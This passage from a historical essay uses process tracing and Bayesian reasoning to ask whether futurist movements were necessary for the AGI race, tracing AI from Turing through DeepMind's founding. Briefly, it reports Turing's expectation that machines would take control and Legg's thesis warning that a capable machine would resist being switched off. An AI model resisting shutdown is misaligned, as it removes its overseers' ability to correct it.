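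A *smoking gun* has high uniqueness and low certainty. Suppose a founder wrote a private letter before the company existed, saying they had turned down a much better-paid job because of the coming Singularity. Few other explanations predict such a letter, but its absence would mean little because people seldom write these things down. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI comes fairly close, but he made it publicly and years later.

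A *doubly decisive* test confirms a hypothesis if it passes and rules it out if it fails, as film from a bank's security camera can show both who robbed the bank and who didn't. Suppose DeepMind's founders had recorded in 2010 what they would do if every futurist investor refused them. A firm offer from an ordinary investor on the same terms would show that they didn't need futurist money, while a settled plan to give up would show that they did. This test would cover only DeepMind's funding. Van Evera warns that such tests are rare and that most evidence is "straw in the wind", which is inconclusive either way.

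People can agree about what a document says and still disagree about what it is evidence for. Some historians think that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 with Spain to seize the Philippines. The leaders' diaries and private letters never mention a plot, but believers in the conspiracy answer that good conspirators leave no records. A defender of the justification hypothesis can similarly answer that founders don't write down that they want money or fame. That may be true, but if letters that mention ambition count in favour of the hypothesis, letters that never mention ambition must count at least slightly against the hypothesis.

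A test can also be unfairly hard. Van Evera cautions against judging a theory where the conditions it needs are missing. Finding no AGI company without futurists in 2005 is poor evidence for the strong claim, because neural networks were then too weak to attract ordinary investors. The same finding for 2020 would be much better evidence.

### Why ideas are hard to trace

In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing*, Alan Jacobs explains that an investigator has to show that people held an idea, that it shaped their decision, and that it did not simply follow from circumstances that would have produced the same decision anyway. The last requirement separates the founding claim from the justification hypothesis.

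Beliefs and incentives are hard to separate because powerful people tend to choose others who share their goals. If a futurist investor backs only founders who talk about the Singularity, every founder he backs both believes in it and has a financial reason to say so.

Private papers help with this, but only partly. Bennett and Checkel cite Yuen Foong Khong's study of the Vietnam War, which compared the historical analogies that American leaders used in public with those in their declassified discussions. The two sets matched, except that the leaders mentioned France's disastrous experience in Vietnam only in private. But people also try to persuade each other in private, as a founder does in a letter pitching a futurist investor.

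Choices that go against self-interest are better evidence of belief. Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China had become more cooperative on arms control out of conviction or to improve its image. He found that it mostly accepted agreements that barely constrained its armed forces and rejected those that would have seriously constrained them. For AI companies, we should look for occasions when a founder's belief about AGI conflicted with his financial interest, and see which he followed.

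### A worked example

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence in a claim. We compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The numbers below illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

Suppose we start out 30% confident that the futurist ideologies were necessary for today's AGI race. We then open the founders' papers and find them full of futurist motives. If the ideologies were necessary, we would almost certainly find this, so we give it a probability of 0.95. But we would probably find it even if they weren't, because a movement can inspire the first people to do something that others would have done soon afterwards. We give that a probability of 0.80. Our new confidence is

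(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

All those documents have moved us by only four percentage points.

Now suppose instead, starting again from 30%, that we find a comparable AGI programme begun by people with no contact with the movement. If the ideologies were necessary, the probability of finding one is perhaps 0.05, which allows for one isolated project or a mistake about who had met whom. If they weren't necessary, it might be 0.50. It shouldn't be much higher, because DeepMind and OpenAI may have preempted programmes that would otherwise have begun. The same calculation lowers the probability that the ideologies were necessary from 30% to about 4%.

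We can also work out what the opposite findings would do.

| Finding | Probability if necessary | Probability if not | Confidence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' papers full of futurist motives | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Founders' papers without such motives | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| An independent AGI programme | 0.05 | 0.50 | 4% |
| No independent AGI programme | 0.95 | 0.50 | 45% |

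On these numbers, documents about motives are weak evidence for or against the strong claim unless they show that the motives were missing, while independent cases are strong evidence. A careful search that found no independent programme would support the strong claim more than any amount of utopian writing by the founders.

Founders who share investors and conferences are likely to write in similar terms whether or not the ideologies were necessary, so after the first few collections of founders' papers, the rest may add almost no evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, insist that we judge each new piece of evidence in light of what we have already counted. If we instead treated ten founders' papers as ten separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, our confidence would rise from 30% to about 70%, which would overstate the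 evidence.

Fairfield and Charman also object to comparing a claim with its bare denial. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. That would be surprising if the killer was a stranger, but much less so if it was A's bitter ex-spouse trying to frame A. "A didn't do it" covers both possibilities, so we can't sensibly say how likely the glove would be if A were innocent until we separate them.

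"Not necessary" also includes both the timing claim, with a delay short enough for a race to exist by now, and the justification hypothesis, so we can split its 70% equally between them. If the papers have a probability of 0.95 under the timing claim and 0.65 under the justification hypothesis, which keeps the average at 0.80, the strong claim still ends at 34%, while the timing claim rises from 35% to 39% and the justification hypothesis falls from 35% to 27%. The papers are mostly evidence against the justification hypothesis. They don't help us decide between the strong claim and the timing claim, because both lead us to expect the same sincere believers.

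Fairfield and Charman accept that numbers like these are partly arbitrary. One remedy they suggest is to report only the ratio between the two probabilities and let readers supply their own starting points. In this example, the papers favour necessity by about 1.2 to 1, and the independent programme counts against it by 10 to 1. A reader who started at 60% would move to 64% based on the papers alone, or to 13% based on the independent programme alone. If we think an independent programme would be unlikely in any case, and cut the 0.50 to 0.10, finding one lowers our estimate only from 30% to 18%. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) thinks this reasoning is useful even to people who would rather leave the numbers out.

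### Cases that are really separate

So looking for independent programmes matters more than looking for believers. It follows Fearon's other strategy, comparing real cases. In the ideal comparison, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century, two cases differ only in the supposed cause. Here that would require two rich countries with the same researchers, computer chips and investors, only one of which had ever had any Extropians, and no such pair exists.

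Mill's methods also treat causes as all or nothing. Sekhon illustrates the problem with a dispute about Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes's evidence counts against the claim if it means that threats always lead to revolution, but supports it if it means that they make revolution more likely. Similarly, one AGI programme without futurists would weaken the claim that futurism was necessary, but wouldn't show that futurism had no influence. A group of such programmes competing with one another would refute the claim that it was necessary.

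The cases have to be independent, however, and that is hard to establish because customs spread between peoples. A custom that has spread from one people to ten others is closer to one case than to eleven. In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among some 350 peoples, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied their neighbours.

Suppose that a company in China announces in 2023 that it wants to build AGI, and that nobody at the company has heard of Extropianism. Its managers have still watched ChatGPT succeed, so they know that such a system is possible and that customers want it. Even if they borrowed none of the movement's beliefs, they may be relying heavily on what companies with futurist founders and investors demonstrated, in which case their decision isn't independent of the movement. The company would be good evidence that ordinary motives can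 keep a race going, but poor evidence that those motives would have started one.

Jacobs's methods for tracing ideas are useful here too. An investigator looks for an earlier source, a route the idea travelled, and people who carried it from one organisation to another. Margaret Weir explained the fortunes of Keynesian economics this way. Its followers quickly found posts in the American government in the 1930s, but the British Treasury kept them out until the Second World War.

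We need to know where an AGI programme's leaders studied and worked, what they had read and, above all, when they made their plans. A plan from before 1988 can't have come from the organised Extropian movement, and one from before 2010 can't have copied DeepMind. One from 2023 was almost certainly influenced by OpenAI. Early cases are therefore the most independent, but they are also the least like today's race because the technology was much weaker.

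### Inventions that several people made

The history of technology has many apparently independent cases. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions made by more than one person at roughly the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and don't depend on any single inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found more than 260 examples. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* recounts that he also noticed people had been independently discovering the phenomenon itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

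If the theory applies to AI, removing a few founders or a whole movement should make little difference. Merton's later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gives more exact conditions. Discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That attention may come from social needs, developments within the science, or both.

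Merton's condition about attention means ideology could still have mattered, since the futurist movement may have drawn attention to AGI while outsiders supplied the knowledge and tools. We can't tell from Merton's theory whether commercial demand or better neural networks would have drawn the same attention a few years later.

The lists are also open to a serious objection, because they contain only discoveries that somebody made. If an idea was within reach and nobody ever had it, it left no record, so we can't count it against the theory. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* makes the related point that many examples of multiple invention show that it isn't rare, but not how often it happens.

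Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the possible discoveries that nobody made, and a calculation shows how many there could be. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that discoverers look interchangeable, almost as if chance had picked them. Suppose chance did pick them, and each possible discovery has one successful discoverer on average in a given period. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random events. About 37% of the discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. A historian could therefore list many multiple discoveries even though more than a third of the possible discoveries had not been made. Some of those would presumably be made later, so these figures fit the timing claim at least as well as they fit inevitability.

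Diffusion affects the lists too, since inventors read the same journals. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* partly answers this problem by pointing out that technologies appeared in much the same order on different continents in ancient times, when the continents had little or no contact. This is better evidence of independence, but those technologies took thousands of years to develop, while the strong claim is about whether a race would exist within a few decades.

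Even if several groups would have found the techniques behind today's AI, it doesn't follow that several companies would have raised billions of dollars and announced that they were aiming at AGI. Multiple discovery can show that the techniques would have been available. To show that others would have used them to pursue AGI, we need evidence about companies and governments with other motives.

### Predictions made in advance

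People who know how a story ended can usually make it fit their theory. One way to guard against this is to write down what each theory predicts before reading the evidence. In the table below, as in the worked example, the timing claim assumes a delay short enough for a race to exist by now. The predictions are tendencies, and several causes may have acted together, so a single cell isn't enough to decide between the theories.

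| Kind of evidence | Strong claim | Timing claim | Justification hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research before the organised movement | Few people seriously aim at human-level machines, or the aim attracts no lasting competition | The aim is old, but support for it comes and goes | The aim is old and returns whenever money and techniques allow |
| Founders' early private papers | Futurist beliefs come before the business plan and survive when they are costly | The same as under the strong claim | Money, rivalry or ambition comes first, and the beliefs change with the audience |
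| Technical discovery | Key methods depend on the movement's people or money | Outsiders find the same methods, some years later | Outsiders find the same methods at about the same time |
| Independent companies and governments | None start an AGI programme, or one isolated exception does, even after the methods work well | Several start, but later than DeepMind and OpenAI did | Several start as soon as AGI looks profitable or militarily useful |
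| Surveys and insiders' estimates | Well-informed people without a stake expect no race by now | They expect a delay of some years | They expect little change in the date |
| Comparable technologies in the past | Large projects don't start without their believers | They start late without their believers | They start on time wherever there is money or rivalry |

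## The aim of human-level machines from 1950 to 2009

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted human-level machines from the beginning, before the Extropians organised in 1988. If only the futurist ideologies made people want such machines, hardly anybody should have wanted them that early. It is harder to explain why most of the founders' successors dropped this aim, and who revived it.

### What the founders wanted

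The British mathematician Alan Turing was apparently the first scientist to discuss the goal of human-level machines, in a lecture in February 1947. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) attributes this claim to John McCarthy, who named the field. In 1950 Turing proposed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 1951 he wrote that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser, 2012).

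In 1955 McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for a summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The four men wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

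In 1957 Herbert Simon, who was working with Allen Newell on a program called the General Problem Solver, said that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He said that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Minsky predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years and calls him clearly overoptimistic.

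I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Popular versions often omit this condition, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

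The argument doesn't establish how much each machine would improve on the last. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the first redesign adds 10 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never score above 120. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this, which Good's definition doesn't guarantee.

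### Whether the founders were already futurists

A defender of the strong claim can reply that these men were futurists in spirit. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who popularised the Singularity, saw some of them as forerunners. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he quotes Good's argument and a report that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history. He admits, though, that von Neumann seems to have meant "normal progress". Minsky is a better example, because he later joined the Extropy Institute's council of advisers and in 1994 published an essay arguing that robots would inherit the Earth and that we should think of them as our children.

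However, Torres and Gebru both place the movement later. At the event that Truthdig transcribed, Torres described the bundle as a "cohesive entity that extends from the late 1980s" to the present. Gebru said that AI has always had eugenicist undertones, and that others had traced them to McCarthy and his colleagues, but that she hadn't seen a direct link until she read Ben Goertzel's work.

Torres's newer definition of a TESCREAList, someone who thinks people ought to create a posthuman species, doesn't fit most of the founders either. Turing expected machines to take control but didn't recommend it. Simon made a forecast. McCarthy doubted in 1974 that it would be good to give an intelligent program a robot body and human-like goals. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine soon, but his stated reason was human survival.

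The strong claim becomes trivially true if "futurist" covers anyone who wanted or expected human-level machines, or if we remove the idea of such machines from history. A more useful version of the reply is that the founders influenced the movement. Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, and the singularitarians took it from Vinge. The movement therefore inherited the goal of human-level machines, but it may still have mattered because it preserved that goal.

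### Who paid the founders

The people who paid for this early work mostly wanted something more modest. Shannon worked for Bell Laboratories and Rochester for IBM. When McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation about the Dartmouth summer, one of its directors doubted there would be money for such a visionary project, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. The foundation eventually granted $7,500, a little over half of what the four had requested.

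Good drafted his paper in 1963. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* points out that he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the American government. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that by the time the paper came out, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

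The largest patron was ARPA, the American defence research agency later renamed DARPA. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, ran its computing office from 1962. He believed computers would matter most to defence where people and machines worked together, and he thought Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy should have enough money for big projects. In 1963 he funded both a large computing project at MIT, which included Minsky's group, and a group of six under McCarthy at Stanford. Nilsson recounts that AI didn't have its own line in ARPA's budget until 1968.

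So ARPA, which wanted better military computing, spent years supporting researchers who wanted human-level machines. It is the second exception, after Bell Laboratories, to the principle that only believers pay for research with no foreseeable product. But ARPA was spending public money during the Cold War, so it is a poor guide to what a private investor would have done in 2010.

### The computing race of the 1980s

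In 1981 Japan announced a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. It alarmed governments and companies in America and Europe, which started programmes of their own.

| Programme | Who ran it | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, from 1982 | Japan's trade ministry, with industry | ¥54.2 billion over ten years, about $380 million | Computers that reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language |
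| MCC, from 1982–83 | A consortium of American computer companies | $50–100 million a year planned | Chips, software and computer design, with some AI |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | DARPA | Just over $1 billion | Military systems, and the AI and computers they needed |
| Alvey, 1983–91 | British government and industry | £350 million recommended | Software, chips, interfaces and knowledge-based systems |
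| ESPRIT, from 1983 | European Economic Community, with industry | 1.5 billion ECU for the first phase | Chips, information processing and industrial applications |

The Japanese project relied on the programming language Prolog, in which running a program means drawing logical inferences. Computers of the early 1980s could draw about 100,000 inferences a second, and the planners hoped to reach at least 100 million by using many processors at once. Their institute built a machine with 512 processors, a theorem prover and a legal reasoning system. But the software had no notable uses, and ordinary workstations soon outperformed the special machines.

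Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, designed Strategic Computing to build the underlying technology and let applications follow. His director, Robert Cooper, knew that Congress would rather pay for specific weapons. Cooper's approach won, and the plan promised an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle management system for the navy and a driverless vehicle for the army. Congress was also worried about Japan. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum testified in June 1983 that reasoning machines were inevitable, and he and Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that America might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

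The technology fell far short of these ambitions. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, between 250 and about 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that computers could manage in 1983. By 1987 the vehicle could drive at 20 km/h and steer round obstacles placed on a road, but shadows and patches in the asphalt caused errors, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The navy shelved its battle management system when DARPA's money ran out. Work on speech and language did better than planned, and DARPA's director claimed that one descendant of the programme, a scheduling tool used in the Gulf War of 1990–91, had repaid all thirty years of the agency's investment in AI.

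These programmes were a race, with large budgets, open rivalry and much talk of falling behind, and all of this happened before the Extropians organised. But none of the official plans aimed at a machine that could do most human intellectual work. Expectations went beyond the plans. Two pioneers of expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules, wrote in 1994 that the technology had "no hope" of producing general human-like intelligence, but that many people were disappointed when it didn't.

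The five programmes also aren't five independent cases. MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT were largely reactions to Japan, and Strategic Computing was partly one, although Kahn also thought the technology was ready. This is Galton's problem again, and it leaves us with closer to one or two cases. They show that once somebody has started an expensive AI race, ordinary rivalry can spread it across three continents within about two years. That makes it more plausible that rivalry alone could have kept the AGI race going after DeepMind, but it is much weaker evidence that rivalry would have led anyone to choose AGI as the goal.

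One project in this race does look like an AGI programme. In 1984 Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the head of MCC and a former director of the National Security Agency, persuaded Douglas Lenat to leave Stanford and give a computer common sense. Lenat's system, Cyc, was to develop in three steps. His staff would first type in a couple of million facts and rules that everybody knows, such as that mammals have hair. Cyc would then be able to read encyclopedias and learn the rest. Finally, it would run experiments to discover things that no human knew.

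Lenat later raised his estimate of the facts required to about 200 million. By 2009 Cyc had over five million general assertions and still couldn't translate typical English questions into its own language without help. For about ten years its funding came from MCC, a consortium of companies worried about Japanese competition that included Motorola, Honeywell and later Kodak. Cyc is therefore an independent case of companies funding something close to AGI. But it was a small part of MCC's much wider programme, and no rival tried to reach the goal before Lenat.

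### How the goal lost its standing

The boom ended in the late 1980s with the AI winter, when funding shrank and few people made bold predictions. According to Nilsson, many researchers turned to machines that would help people instead of replacing them, and became satisfied with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to larger computer systems.

Nilsson is a good witness to this change because he had worked in AI at Stanford and the research institute SRI since about 1960, and disliked the field's direction. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) argued that AI had begun with the aim of general problem-solving programs and then shifted to highly specialised ones. He thought it was about to turn back, but ten years later he was still urging the field to pursue human-level AI, in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" The joke in that title depends on most of his colleagues not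 taking the subject seriously.

Some AI researchers rejected the aim of human-level machines on principle. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI needn't imitate people, just as aeroplanes fly without imitating birds. They added that there is no shortage of humans and that we already have reliable ways of making more. Minsky took the opposite view and complained in 2003 that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s.

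Nilsson's 2005 article also proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes him as calling for a focused effort to build machines that could do most of them. More than a decade later, OpenAI's charter used nearly the same idea in its phrase "most economically valuable work". MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, included Nilsson's test among possible definitions in *What is AGI?* (2013), and a group of AGI researchers adopted his version as their common goal. So the futurists borrowed the definition of AGI that suits companies best from the old mainstream of AI.

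His motives were ordinary too. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, welcomed the prospect that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, since most people would rather do something other than their jobs. In his 2010 history he predicted that the chance to replace expensive workers would create a "strong and irresistible urge" to build human-level machines, and that curiosity about the brain would also motivate people to build them. He had little sympathy with the movement, and found some of Kurzweil's forecasts "rather outlandish". His prediction is good evidence against the strong claim because he wrote it before the race began. But Nilsson expected human-level AI only "sometime in this century", and even if people strongly want to build it, they can take decades to find investors.

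### The people who revived it

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that could match or surpass the human brain and replace people in practically any industrial or military operation, and he worried that such technologies would set off an arms race. He wrote the paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that attracted many of the same people as the Extropians, but he later became a critic of transhumanism. Almost nobody took up the phrase from Gubrud, but his paper shows that it is at least ten years older than Torres suggested in telling Truthdig's audience that Goertzel coined the term AGI in 2007.

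Around 2002, Goertzel needed a name for the subject of a book he was putting together, and Legg, who had worked at Goertzel's failed dot-com company Webmind, suggested the same phrase, "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss, an entrepreneur with Extropian connections who had started a general AI company in 2001, adopted it as well. None of them knew about Gubrud's paper, so the term AGI is itself a small example of multiple discovery.

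The book finally appeared in 2007. Goertzel, Voss and Yudkowsky wrote for it, but so did Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at an AI institute in Switzerland. Hutter had published a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent in 2000, and Schmidhuber had been working on machines that improve their own learning since the 1980s. The community around the book held a workshop near Washington in 2006 and its first full conference in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel was the link between the conferences and the futurist movement, as he chaired the organisation that sponsored the conferences and was also the Singularity Institute's director of research. Another organiser, Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, had built a program for the American navy that negotiated new postings with sailors.

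Without the futurist movement, Hutter, Schmidhuber and Franklin would probably have done much the same research, as would Lenat, who had moved Cyc into his own company in 1994. DARPA would still have funded its Personalized Assistant that Learns, a programme of the 2000s to build software that could reason, learn from experience and cope with surprises. More than thirty universities and companies worked on its main system, CALO, and the agency described the programme as its first broad effort of this kind since Strategic Computing. The goal of broadly intelligent machines would therefore have survived without the futurists, in scattered laboratories and with modest ambitions.

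The name, the book and the conferences are much less likely to have existed without the movement. Goertzel did a great deal of the organising, and no one outside the movement was then doing the same job. Nilsson had been calling for work on human-level machines since 1995 but had not created a community around it. DARPA spent roughly 600 times as much on Strategic Computing as Thiel is known to have given the Singularity Institute, but that money went to battle management and driverless vehicles. The movement spent its small budget directly on superintelligence and on meetings where people who wanted to build it could find one another and, sometimes, an investor.

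This history supports the timing claim better than the strong claim. The goal was decades older than the movement, and support for it rose and fell with the technology and the money. The absence of a lasting competition before 2010, even in the 1980s when governments were spending freely on AI, is only weak evidence for the strong claim, because the technology of the time couldn't have sustained a race to AGI no matter who wanted one.

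## The founding record of DeepMind

DeepMind had no serious AGI rival in 2010, so competition can't explain why Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded it. That leaves their own motives and those of their funders. Most of the evidence is recollection. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for over thirty hours for a biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and has retold much of the material since. Most of these people spoke after ChatGPT had made AGI a respectable subject, when they could easily misremember having always believed in it. A few documents from 2008 and 2009 don't have this problem, but they mostly concern Legg.

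### Legg and the transhumanists

Legg had by far the closest ties to the futurist movement. He later said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him around 2001 that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. He also worked for Goertzel at Webmind before doing a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, with Jürgen Schmidhuber as his second adviser.

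Legg's thesis was about AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent, according to *Machine Super Intelligence*, the Università della Svizzera italiana's notice of his June 2008 defence. AIXI makes predictions by considering every explanation of past observations that a computer program could express, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could do this, because it requires unlimited computing power, but AIXI gave Legg a way to discuss superintelligence mathematically. According to tianpan.co's (2026) chapter-by-chapter summary of Mallaby's book, the thesis ends with a warning that a capable machine would try to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal, because it couldn't reach that goal once it was off.

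The movement gave Legg a little money. According to his biography in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, after his doctorate he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute and a research grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. By 2009 he was a researcher at University College London (UCL), where he met Hassabis.

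Mallaby says that a talk Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He probably means the one at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October. The Lecture List names the UK Transhumanist Association as the organiser, and *ExtroBritannia* (estropico, 2009) advertised the talk on the Extropians' mailing list. About 50 people came. Wood (2009), who chaired it, writes in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the climax was the last of the 43 slides, titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". Mallaby has watched a video of the talk. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he told the podcaster Ferriss that Legg argued that better algorithms, more data and faster computers would lead to an intelligence explosion that people might not control. Legg giggled when someone in the audience asked how to stop it.

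Futurist ideas clearly reached one of the founders before the company existed. That passes the hoop test described earlier, and if Mallaby is right about the talk, the link is much stronger. But Legg opens his abstract, reproduced in Wood (2009), *Machine super intelligence*, by asking what had happened to AI's "original goal" of building an intelligent machine. He was reviving the old aim of Turing and McCarthy, and he could have learned it from Hutter and Schmidhuber without meeting any transhumanists. It is harder to say where he would have picked up the urgency, if not from transhumanists. Even his advisers moved in these circles. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on Hutter's talk at that year's Singularity Summit, where Schmidhuber also spoke. Speaking at a conference is weak evidence of belief, though, and Hutter spent at least the first ten minutes on Ockham's razor, induction and Turing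 machines.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis took a different route to AI. He was a chess master at 13 and helped to write the hit computer game *Theme Park* as a teenager. He then turned down his employer's offer of more than a million in today's dollars to stay, and went to Cambridge to study computer science. According to Mallaby, he had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17. Reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in his late teens persuaded him that computers would one day do whatever a brain can.

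In 1998 Hassabis founded a games company, Elixir Studios. Its main game was supposed to simulate about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and daily routine. The version released five years later covered a single city, and Elixir closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL, where he found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also struggled to imagine new experiences. He concluded that an intelligent machine would need something like imagination too.

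None of this required the futurist movement. Hofstadter's book appeared nine years before *Extropy* magazine, and by founding Elixir, Hassabis showed that he was willing to start an ambitious AI-flavoured company in London when there was hardly any venture capital there. In *Demis Hassabis* (2024), an interview for the Nobel Prize website, he says that he has worked on AI all his life because he is "passionate about science and finding out knowledge", and that stories of Bell Laboratories inspired the way he set up DeepMind. Thiel thought Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university, and that he founded a company because that wasn't possible.

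Mallaby goes further and says that Hassabis "would've done AI anyway", but Ferriss had asked only whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind without reading *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity from aliens. Hassabis identifies strongly with the boy, but he was about 30 when he read the book, so it can't have started his interest in AI. Mallaby wasn't talking about Legg or the Summit, and his claim about Legg's talk suggests the opposite conclusion.

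The dates don't settle whether Hassabis got the plan from Legg's Halloween talk. He told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared "for a year" for his first meeting with Thiel, in August 2010. If he meant exactly a year, he began about two months before the talk and can't have got the plan from it. But he may have been rounding up from nine months, in which case he began after the talk.

It seems very likely that Hassabis would have started another company or laboratory using AI even if he had never met Legg. It is much less certain that he would have announced in 2010 that its purpose was AGI, since the last time he had a free choice, he made a computer game.

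It is also unclear whether Hassabis counts as a futurist. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He did share that crowd's idea of a "singleton", which here meant one secluded team of elite scientists building superintelligence safely, without competitors. He therefore wanted AGI but not a race. He also told Mallaby that understanding nature would bring him closer to "what I would call God". That is a grand motive, but many physicists have talked this way, and it doesn't meet Torres's newer test, which is whether someone says that people ought to create a posthuman species.

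More recently Hassabis has adopted the movement's vocabulary. He told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". But the word was common in the industry by then. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Hassabis's use of the word in 2026 is weak evidence of what he believed in 2010.

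Suleyman is the hardest founder to fit into an ideological explanation. He left Oxford to set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights for the Mayor of London, and then co-founded a consultancy that applied conflict resolution to social problems. His best friend was Hassabis's younger brother, and Hassabis reportedly pitched DeepMind to him over a game of poker. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, but Suleyman said he wanted to build AI for its "huge benefits", a reason any social reformer might give. He later mattered a great deal as a negotiator, but in 2010 someone else with a gift for organisation could probably have taken his place.

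### A chess story for Thiel

Hassabis met Thiel through Legg. According to millicosm's retelling of Mallaby's account in *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues confirm Yudkowsky's part but place the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, where Hassabis noticed a chessboard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby says the two men met at the conference and the real pitch came at the house the next day. In both versions, Hassabis first approached Thiel through chess. He knew that Thiel loved the game, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and left his company for later.

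Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, put in £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, for roughly half of DeepMind.

Yudkowsky's introduction was hardly necessary for this meeting. Thiel was at the event, Legg knew people there, and Hassabis had spent months working out what to say to Thiel, so somebody else could have introduced them. The Summit is much harder to replace, because it brought people who wanted to build superintelligence into the same room as a rich man who had already spent money on the subject. No other conference in 2010 did this on the same scale, and the Summit wouldn't have existed without the movement.

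Thiel may have had two reasons to invest, either of which would have been enough. He had supported the Singularity Institute for years, and at the 2009 Summit he gave a talk that The New Atlantis describes as "making the economic case for the Singularity". He also liked unfashionable bets and founders who would never give up. His partner Luke Nosek, whom Mallaby credits with getting the deal done, had backed Musk's rocket company SpaceX and was looking for the next Musk, which is an ordinary motive for a venture capitalist. Nosek might have backed Hassabis even if the Extropians had never existed, provided that Hassabis could get a meeting with him.

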